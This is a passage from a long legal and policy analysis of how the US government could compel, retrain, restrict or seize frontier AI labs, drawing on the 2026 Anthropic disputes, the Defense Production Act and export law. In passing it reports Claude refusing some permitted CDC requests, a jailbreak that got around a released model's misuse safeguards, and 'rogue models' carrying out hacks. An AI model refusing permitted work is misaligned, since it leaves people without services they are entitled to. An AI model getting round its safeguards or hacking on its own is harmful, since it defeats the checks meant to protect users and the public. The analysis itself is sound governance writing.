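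Anthropic would reply that it sells Claude to nobody without restrictions, so the government is asking for something new. It could add that its two limits had applied to the department's use from the start, which makes them look much like regular terms. Bullock thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language slightly favours the government, and that seems right for a demand that doesn't require changing the model.

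A government win would change less than it appears to. The restrictions in the military contract are promises, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. The department could already have used Claude for surveillance by breaking the contract. An order would give it legal permission, but would not remove the refusals the model learned in training. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners helped fix the problem, but a lab acting under protest might be less helpful.

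### A retrained model

To remove those refusals, the government would have to make the lab retrain the model. It could also base this demand on the Act's text, which defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, a description that could cover retraining. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have long maintained that the government can use the Act to make companies accept contracts for things they don't normally produce.

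Baker answers that if Congress meant that, it should have said so clearly, and it didn't. The regulation supports him, since by default a company may refuse to perform a service it doesn't offer. Facts from the California case also support him. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The department tests each replacement before using it, so a Claude without refusals would plainly be a new product.

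Anthropic would also rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts refuse to find a vast power in vague statutory language. The Supreme Court had just struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on a law allowing him to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergencies or national security, though, as Endrias and Rozenshtein note, only two other justices joined him on that point. The government could answer that Congress passed the DPA to direct industry, so it certainly intended some compulsion. That argument is strong for priority orders but weakens as demands move further from what the company already sells.

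The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other powers. In New York, a magistrate judge refused because the government wanted authority that "Congress chose not to confer". In California, a judge ordered Apple to help unlock a phone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. Apple fought the order, but the FBI found another way to unlock the phone before the courts settled the dispute. The DPA, which expressly allows compulsion, would give the government a stronger legal basis than it had against Apple. Still, the New York case shows that a judge may be reluctant to make a company's engineers build something the company thinks should not exist.

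Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question. If decisions about training are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, an order to strip out a model's refusals would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic sorting of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that goes. The government could argue that it is only buying a tool, and that a model inside a classified targeting system has no audience. Judge Lin's ruling doesn't settle this, because she protected Anthropic's public statements about its model, which are ordinary political speech, and didn't have to decide whether training a model is speech too.

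Of the demands Hegseth could have made of a lab in February, a demand to change its model is the one the lab would have the best chance of defeating. Even if the lab lost, a judge would find it hard to tell whether its engineers had done the work well, and some engineers might resign rather than do it.

### The weights

Nobody is known to have demanded a lab's weights under the DPA. The government would probably start from the Act's definition of "materials", which covers products and the technical information that goes with using them, and argue that it may allocate weights like any other material. It could point out that Anthropic already supplies versions of Claude to the department or its main contractors and can't access or control them afterwards.

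The lab would say that supplying a finished model for a customer to run is different from handing over the files for the government to copy, study and retrain. It sells the use of a model and has never supplied its most advanced weights to anyone. The DPA's history also supports the lab, because the 1950 act had a separate title that let the president requisition property for national defence, and Congress let that title lapse in 1953. A court might well conclude that the power to take property lapsed with that title, leaving only a power to direct production and distribution.

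The lab could also argue that the Fifth Amendment entitles it to compensation, but that argument wouldn't let it keep the weights. The amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. It also held that an owner generally can't block a taking that the law authorizes if it can sue for payment later. Courts base compensation on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. A lab that still had its own copy and all its customers might have lost little that a court could put a price on, even if the government now had the most powerful AI in the world.

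### Seizing the lab itself

To take over a whole lab, the government would need authority other than the DPA. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman, because no statute authorized the seizure and a president can't make law by himself, even in wartime.

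The DPA still had its requisition title at the time, but Truman's lawyers had found the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". A government racing to secure an AI system would also be tempted to bypass a slow legal procedure.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the standard test for these cases. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. An order to seize a lab would be hard to defend under this test unless the president could point to a statute authorizing it.

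In the case of the railways, the president had legal authority to take control. A 1916 law let him take over transport systems in time of war. In December 1917, with the country at war and freight backed up, President Wilson took over the railways by proclamation. Three months later Congress passed a law that based the owners' compensation on their average earnings over three earlier years. The government ran the railways until March 1920, then returned them to their owners.

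One surviving seizure statute, the Selective Service Act of 1948, lets the president place orders for articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to deliver. A general-purpose model with millions of civilian customers doesn't fit that description well. A version built only for the military might fit it better, and making one gives the government a slightly stronger claim to the facility where it is made.

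Anthropic relied on *Youngstown* in 2026 to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument, finding that the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. But a president has far more freedom over what agencies buy than over a private company's property, so a lab facing seizure would have a much better case. Such a lab would also need the rule that judges can restrain the officials who carry out a president's command even when they can't restrain the president, and the court relied on *Youngstown* for that rule in the same order.

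Compensating a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be expensive, and the amount would be hard to calculate if the company's value was rising by the week. But this wouldn't delay a takeover much, because a court can settle the amount afterwards.

A bigger weakness in the lab's position is that even a very fast court ruling could come too late. The Supreme Court decided the steel case less than eight weeks after the seizure, and the government held the mills for almost all of that time. The owners then got back the same mills they had lost. But if officials held a lab for eight weeks, they could copy its weights and question its staff, and no judge could restore the lost secrecy.

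### Why a threat can be enough

This uncertainty helps a government that only wants a lab to give in, because a company that might lose and can't wait for a ruling has good reason to settle. Rozenshtein observed in February that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change how companies behaved. Baker had made the same point about the DPA generally.

By the time of the ultimatum, other leading companies had reportedly accepted the department's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. The day after Anthropic's designation, OpenAI announced its own contract for classified systems. It said it had kept limits much like Anthropic's, but Endrias and Rozenshtein note a dispute over whether those limits only restate existing law and policies, which the government can change when it likes.

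Anthropic held out, and was well placed to do so. It told the court that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, but Judge Lin suspended most of them within a month, and the government's lawyers later pointed out that the company's valuation had gone up. On 8 April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation made under the 2018 law, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company during an active military conflict, so that designation stayed in force while the case went on. A lab with fewer commercial customers, or one whose cloud suppliers had been scared off, might not have held out until August.

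Judge Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Making an example of one company can intimidate others even if that company wins its case, and the September ruling made the threat more serious. Contractors now have to consider that a limit they write openly into a contract may later be grounds for blacklisting them.

Congress could settle much of this quickly, either when it renews the DPA or in the annual defence bill. It could say that the Act covers modified models and model weights, or bring back the requisition title of 1950. It could also forbid officials to use the Act against a lab's safety limits. Rozenshtein would prefer that Congress write rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance, which would resolve most of the dispute between Anthropic and the department. Congress has targeted particular companies before. In 2018 it passed a law to stop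 agencies contracting with firms that used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

In an emergency, Congress can approve what a president has already done. Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks on 6 March 1933, and on 9 March Congress introduced and passed a law confirming his action. But when Truman reported the steel seizure to Congress the next morning, and wrote again twelve days later, Congress did nothing. A clear statute would defeat an objection based on the major questions doctrine, which is among the best arguments a lab has for keeping its weights, but no statute could remove the duty to pay compensation or the free-speech objection to forced retraining.

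## Could a government order a developer to stop?

An order to stop demands less of a lab than an order to retrain a model or hand over its weights, because the lab only has to switch something off, not put skilled people to work for the government. The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's two strongest models off the market came close to an order to stop. Officials relied on export law, which let them cut off customers quickly but gave them very little power over research inside the company.

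### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations that defend software against attack. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and supplier, then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's protections) that worked on Fable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to the White House, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

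Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. He told the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. He also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. It protested the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), arguing that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company added that applying that standard to every lab would essentially stop new releases.

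The two sides still disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's version. In Rozenshtein's summary, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it had refused. Anthropic later ran the same test on eight other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to protect anyone from this technique. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the government had given it no details of the danger in the letter.

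After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick partly relented on 26 June and let listed American companies and agencies use Mythos without a licence. As Reddie (2026) noted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable remained switched off, but Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day.

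Anthropic made concessions to get the restrictions on its models lifted. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, according to DW. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if the company fell short. Anthropic separately offered officials earlier access to important new models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued work already under way. Even so, the government had gained more influence over future models within three weeks of using a power to stop two existing ones.

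### How export law reached an AI model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides what American companies may send abroad. It usually does this through published rules that apply to everyone, but it can also write privately to a single company to say that a particular export now needs a licence. This is known as an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. The bureau had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

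The bureau also didn't need other departments to agree. According to S&P Global (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications for export licences, but the bureau doesn't need their approval to send a letter that imposes a licence requirement.

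Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first lets the Commerce Department require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. He warned of that risk in the letter, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country, including close allies. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for such a broad use of this power. The second allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had skipped the interagency and public notice process that this power requires.

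The order could reach people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. If a French engineer on a work visa opens a model's weights in San Francisco, the lab is treated as having exported them to France. The rule doesn't cover lawful permanent residents, so the same engineer could still work with the weights if they had a green card.

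Weights fit this rule fairly well, because they are the technology itself. It is less clear whether a lab exports anything when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer, because the user never receives the weights or the code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

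Commerce could answer that a model leaks through its replies. In distillation, a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. The Harvard essay replies by comparing models to ordinary programs. With great effort, engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code people wrote from the version a machine runs, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the machine's version. If the possibility of slow reconstruction doesn't make sharing that version a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a conversation with a model one.

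Rozenshtein suggested a narrower argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. Working attack code that Fable wrote for someone abroad might therefore be an export. That would support a ban on certain answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign users, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block those answers. Another difficulty is that Lutnick's letter named the models rather than particular outputs. The critics have the better legal case on ordinary users, though a court deferring to the government on national security might disagree.

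On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let the Commerce Department control a foreigner's use of an item over a network if the secretary finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today, although a vote in one chamber can't settle what an older law means. In August the bill was still before the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

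No court settled the question either. Anthropic obeyed the order, but a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada who used Fable, sued in Washington on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A week later the government lifted the controls and Legion dropped the case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records. The government can therefore issue another such order without a ruling against it. A lab that received one would have to either switch its model off while it sued or leave the model on and risk prosecution.

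### A system that the lab never releases

Suppose a lab trains a system that can do most AI research by itself. Instead of selling it, the lab runs thousands of copies in American data centres to design the next system, and keeps selling an older model to the public. Alarmed officials send the lab a letter like Lutnick's, naming the new system.

Export controls on the new system would cut off no customers, because it has none, and the lab's income from the older model would continue. Any foreign employees working on the new system would have to stop unless they had green cards or the government granted licences. Froman pointed out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that some of the people who built and maintained Anthropic's models were foreign nationals. Rozenshtein warned that a lab might lose the researchers it needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

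Losing those people could hurt a lab badly while humans still did the essential research, but it would hurt less as each generation of the system took over more of their work. The order would therefore do least to slow a lab whose self-improvement was furthest along. Commerce also dropped this restriction for Mythos after two weeks, when it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff.

Export law would give officials stronger powers if the lab wanted to run the system overseas. Copying the weights to a data centre in Norway or the Gulf sends the technology abroad, so the dispute about remote use wouldn't arise. This might seriously limit a lab that was short of computing power at home. But export law applies only when a foreign person or destination is involved, so it offers no obvious way to stop a US lab's American staff from running its system on machines in the United States.

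The Remote Access Security Act wouldn't close this gap, because it too covers only foreign persons. It might give the government more power over foreign staff, since its definition covers any foreign person who uses an item over a network from a different location. Under that wording, a foreign researcher in San Francisco who sends work to a model in an Indiana data centre would be covered, even if they never opened the weights.

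Controls on release can still slow research indirectly, because labs pay for chips partly with income from customers and money from investors who expect more customers. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), the former White House official Chris McGuire wondered how much investment would continue if the government told even one or two of the three leading American labs that they couldn't release anything more capable. Over a year or two, a ban might leave a lab short of computing power. It would do little within a few months, because the lab would be using chips it already had.

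Officials would also have to know that the system existed. California's SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But this reporting duty doesn't give the state the power to stop the research. For that, a government would need a different legal basis, perhaps the DPA or a new statute, or the cooperation of the companies that supply the lab's computing. None of these has yet stopped research at a frontier lab.

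### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they may choose together with officials. The White House reportedly shortened this period from a planned 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

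The executive order expressly bars reading this part as authority for compulsory licensing or approval. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that this part still creates the main thing a licensing system would need, a government test for deciding when a model is dangerous.

OpenAI soon showed that a voluntary arrangement could delay a release. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman called this bad news and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for wide release. The delay was short and no public legal order required it, but OpenAI had just seen the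 government force a competitor to withdraw its best products.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing and that the action against Anthropic contradicts the June executive order. The second claim is weaker than it looks, because the order's disclaimer limits only the part in which it appears. It doesn't limit Commerce's separate export powers, so a lab's lawyers couldn't have used it to defeat Lutnick's letter.

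The charge of licensing is stronger. An earlier essay in Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block any compulsory permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. But a lab that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court. Kessler was fairly open about the pressure on labs to agree. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next lab come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

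Labs here can neither read the standard they have to meet nor appeal if officials refuse, as a company seeking an ordinary licence usually can. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to make it public. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly approve early access for one political party and not the other, or hold back a model that competes with one in which his family has invested. Its examples are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism while the rules are secret. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because officials acted arbitrarily and only after the model was in use.

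Froman concluded from the June order that the government, not companies, will now decide whether a model is too dangerous. That is largely true of models the public can buy, but much less true of those a lab builds and uses itself. A lab with no plans to release a system has no launch for officials to delay and no trusted partners to choose. The classified test also measures hacking, so a system that was brilliant at AI research but ordinary at hacking might not qualify as a covered model.

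### Proposals for a power to block

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei had asked Congress to let the government block models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier AI to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before carrying passengers. He proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risk. He wanted the law to limit this power to those dangers and protect companies against political favouritism.

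Anthropic published a fuller plan under the same title. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, at companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, so they would be substantial even for the richest labs. Compulsory testing could reveal an unreleased research system. But the plan would give the government power to block "deployment", which would cover a lab's use of its own model only if a statute defined the word that way. Amodei accepts that governments may need harsher measures, perhaps fairly soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

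Other proposals followed over the summer. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules could apply to a model before anyone outside the lab uses it, whereas controls on release cannot. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, responded to hacks by rogue models, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). In September, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing their own safety bill. Semafor's sources thought it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

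The usefulness of a blocking power depends on what officials would have to prove. Anthropic's June plan would let them block a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". If the company's account of the facts is right, Lutnick's order would have failed that test, because the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from older models. A stricter law might also require the harm to be imminent.

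A lab that could be forced to give up its best models by a letter with no details of the danger has good reason to want officials to meet a demanding standard. But a law requiring officials to prove to a court in advance that a catastrophe was imminent could also protect a lab in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A system designing a better system may harm nobody for months, and the danger would come from what it builds. Officials would have to prove that this danger was imminent, using evidence held mostly by the lab they were trying to stop.

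Congress could instead let the government act first and justify its order afterwards. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Such an order could take effect as quickly as Lutnick's letter, and a judge could still end it. To cover a system used only inside a lab, the law would have to apply to research as well as release, and give officials the right to inspect the computers running the system.

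## Could a state run a lab it had seized?

A government that seized a lab would get its offices, its computers and a model that would soon be out of date. To stay ahead, it would have to build the next model, and it could lose much of the knowledge needed for that if employees resigned.

### What a seizure would miss

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard assumes that a determined government will find a legal way to seize a lab, and asks what it would have afterwards. President Truman could take over the steel mills in 1952 and leave the same managers making the same steel because the process was already known. Frontier labs have no such settled process. Researchers choose many of the settings for a large training run by judgement, then trust that patterns from small experiments will hold at full size. Sometimes an experiment works far better than expected and nobody knows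 why, and when an ordinary run disappoints, finding the fault takes painstaking work.

A government that seized a lab could read its code and records of past experiments and pass them to a more cooperative lab, which would be quicker than moving hardware. But an improvement designed for one lab's models may not work on another's, and jhallard thinks much of the most valuable knowledge is tacit, so the files would not contain it.

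The people who have this knowledge are hard to persuade with money. jhallard guesses that a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th, and reports that a surprising share of the core researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Many care more about the lab's mission and interesting problems than about another million. OpenAI recruited top researchers when it was a non-profit that could offer them little financial gain, and Anthropic began when senior OpenAI employees left over disagreements about safety.

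Governments have trouble hiring leading AI experts even without coercion. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, called staffing the biggest hurdle for a government that wants to build its own AI. He objected to the assumption that hiring and keeping them is "just a matter of cutting a bigger check".

A lab's progress also depends on its earlier successes. Good models attract users, whose activity supplies training data for the next model and revenue that helps the lab raise money for chips. Better coding models also speed up the research itself. jhallard mentions reports that staff at xAI, Elon Musk's lab, were programming with Claude until Anthropic cut off their access, which suggests that even a rival lab saw a disadvantage in using tools a few weeks behind the best. In early 2026 investors valued the labs at about 25 times their revenue, although the companies were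 far from profitable. The labs had also promised to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing, which made sense only if investors kept expecting rapid progress.

### The price of each step

jhallard carries the invented conflict between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which the newest model refuses some military work, all the way to government control. Getting access to a model costs the government little. The lab keeps its customers and investors, though employees who dislike the deal begin preparing for the next dispute.

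The problems get worse when the government tries to direct the training. Anthropic eventually obeys an order to remove the refusals, but the job takes twice as long as usual. Employees stop working late, answer messages more slowly and more formally, and write memos to protect themselves. Nobody openly resists, and officials see only that the lab has delivered the model.

Three or four important people then leave within a month. jhallard expects senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as their developers intend, to leave first, because the order affects their work most directly and they can afford to quit. Managers reorganize the teams around the gaps, newcomers have to learn fragile systems, and the delay spreads to work unrelated to the military.

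In the last stage, the public conflict and the resignations frighten investors, and the lab struggles to pay for the computing it has ordered. Its collapse would hurt the cloud companies too, so the government guarantees its debts and asks for board seats, regular reports and more classified work in return. Classified work requires security clearances, which divide the staff into those who may discuss a project and those who may not. Employees who came for the money leave as their shares lose value, customers move to better models, and the government ends up in charge of a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

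A state that seizes a lab can replace its chief executive, but it can't make researchers work 80 hours a week. It may also not notice if research slows down. Officials can check benchmark scores, audits and contract compliance, but they would find it much harder to see from outside how fast a team turns ideas into better models.

This scenario depends heavily on the lab having close rivals. If one lab were far ahead, a researcher who resigned would have to give up frontier work, and customers would have no better model to buy. The same would be true if the government took over all the leading labs at once. Even then, some people would leave on principle or retire.

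Moving abroad wouldn't restore it for most of them. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that a lab would need to take millions of chips with it, while chip smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. Moving hundreds or thousands of employees would also attract attention long before they had all left. A government that pressed too hard could lose many researchers to other countries, but it probably wouldn't lose a working lab.

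### How staff have used their leverage

OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how much bargaining power a lab's staff can have. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, as its bylaws allowed. On Monday 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped to remove Altman and now apologized. Altman was back by Wednesday with a largely new board, although he did not regain his own seat.

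The board had the legal right to give orders, but within five days it found that it could do little without the staff. A government would face the same problem, but it would be harder for staff to resist. OpenAI's employees could leave for Microsoft, which had just hired Altman to lead a new research team. Major investors wanted him back, and a pending share sale that valued the company at $86 billion gave employees a financial reason to want it intact. Many were also loyal to Altman and were trying to get him reinstated. A government could warn its contractors, including Microsoft, against hiring people who walked out, and it might have the chief executive on its side.

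Meta's experience shows how hard it is to rebuild a leading team from individual recruits. The company hired researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI with packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet jhallard judged in early 2026 that it still had not rejoined the leading American labs. This is a serious warning for a government that plans to seize the chips and hire a new team. It is less relevant to a government that seizes a lab with its staff, because those researchers already know how to work together and the government would need to keep them rather than recruit a new team.

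Many staff at rival labs responded to the February dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, but few resigned. An open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the department's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 from Google. By 28 February there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI employees also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models.

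Dean was among more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who backed Anthropic in a court brief, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). By then nearly 900 people had signed the open letter. OpenAI had nevertheless made its own deal with the department, and Nolan names only one employee who had resigned over it, Caitlin Kalinowski. She led hardware and robotics, so OpenAI probably lost little of the knowledge that goes into its language models when she left.

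The 93 OpenAI signatories were about 2 per cent of a workforce that had grown to roughly 4,500, whereas about 97 per cent of staff signed the 2023 letter. The comparison is a little unfair, because the new letter was about a military contract and the old one about who ran the company. But it suggests that many researchers will object to a government's demands without quitting. The government also hadn't ordered anyone to retrain a model against their will, which is what starts the resignations in jhallard's scenario. At Anthropic, where such an order would have been most likely, the leaders were already refusing.

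Staff protests can also succeed at one company without stopping the government. In 2018, employees' objections helped persuade Google not to renew its work on Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone images. Nolan notes that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. A protest at the only lab with a frontier system would be much more powerful, because the government couldn't give the work to another lab.

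Support from other labs may not be dependable. In mid-June, days after the government restricted Anthropic's two strongest models, The Information questioned in a headline whether the company was losing goodwill with AI researchers. The June order also put direct pressure on staff by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models. jhallard had suggested that a government might also use immigration rules to pressure staff, speeding up visas for employees of cooperative labs and making life harder for those at defiant ones. That could move researchers between American labs or drive them out of the country.

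Investors have so far reacted very differently from those in jhallard's scenario, where a public fight with the executive branch and some prominent resignations leave the lab short of money before the government seizes any chips. In June 2026, four months after the dispute began, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion and reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may have expected Anthropic to win in court or settle, and a real seizure could still frighten them. Even so, the threats of 2026 did much less financial damage than those in the scenario, which suggests that a government can apply more pressure than the scenario implies before it harms the lab it wants.

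### Cowen's objection

In June 2026, after the order against Anthropic, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, on his blog Marginal Revolution, that the government "cannot nationalize these companies and then proceed to run them effectively". He listed this as one of several constraints on the government and gave no separate argument for it, but two of his other points support it. The labs rely on foreigners for a significant share of their best people, and the order had made recruiting them much harder. The government also needs the labs to stay in business and wants their share sales to go reasonably well.

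According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen had argued more fully in March that nationalization would hand the lead to competitors, because private companies had built the strongest models and governments had usually failed to scale up advanced software projects. Cowen sits on the Economic Advisory Board of Anthropic, a party to the dispute, as he disclosed in a column quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Some Links* (2026).

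In a June post, he suggested that the government would probably take some precautions and then allow the models back, perhaps with extra safeguards. That is roughly what happened by 1 July. He also expected the confrontation to recur, weakening both the companies and the government each time. The quick retreat fits his view that the government needs the labs as working businesses. It is weaker evidence of whether officials could run a lab, since they never tried.

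The record of government software projects is a good reason to doubt that civil servants could manage a frontier lab today. But Cowen's objection, like jhallard's, depends on the lab needing many talented people who won't work well for the government, and the labs are trying to remove that need.

### When the staff matter less

jhallard concedes that the whole argument about staff leverage may have an expiry date. A lab that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure. If 15 executives supervised research that AI mostly did by itself, the lab would look more like an ordinary defence contractor, which governments know how to handle. Officials can threaten an executive with personal liability or have the board replace them, and neither method works well on a large group of researchers. jhallard calls waiting for this change "nationalization by patience", and thinks it may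 be the most likely outcome in the long run.

Automation has gone furthest in programming. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before 2025. TechSpot reported that the AI-written share at Google rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 50 per cent in late 2025 and 75 per cent in 2026.

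These figures make the staff look more dispensable than they are, because writing code is only part of research. If researchers spent half their time on work that AI couldn't speed up, even instant coding would only double what they finished. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argues that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, though he says some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people.

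OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides more detailed evidence. Until June, the company's coding agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. OpenAI said it now had an automated "research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and the agents did very little high-level planning. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once.

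If those figures are right, a government that took over OpenAI would get a lot of labour from AI agents, which can't resign, but it would still need researchers to direct them. It might need fewer researchers to explain how the lab works, because OpenAI's agents have become good at fixing problems in its internal research systems. Fewer people now attend the sessions where experts used to help colleagues with experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Some know-how that only employees once had now seems to be available from software, which a government could seize along with the computers.

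OpenAI also notes that computing power may become a more important limit on progress as other bottlenecks shrink. That would favour the state, which is much better at directing chips and electricity to a project than at motivating researchers.

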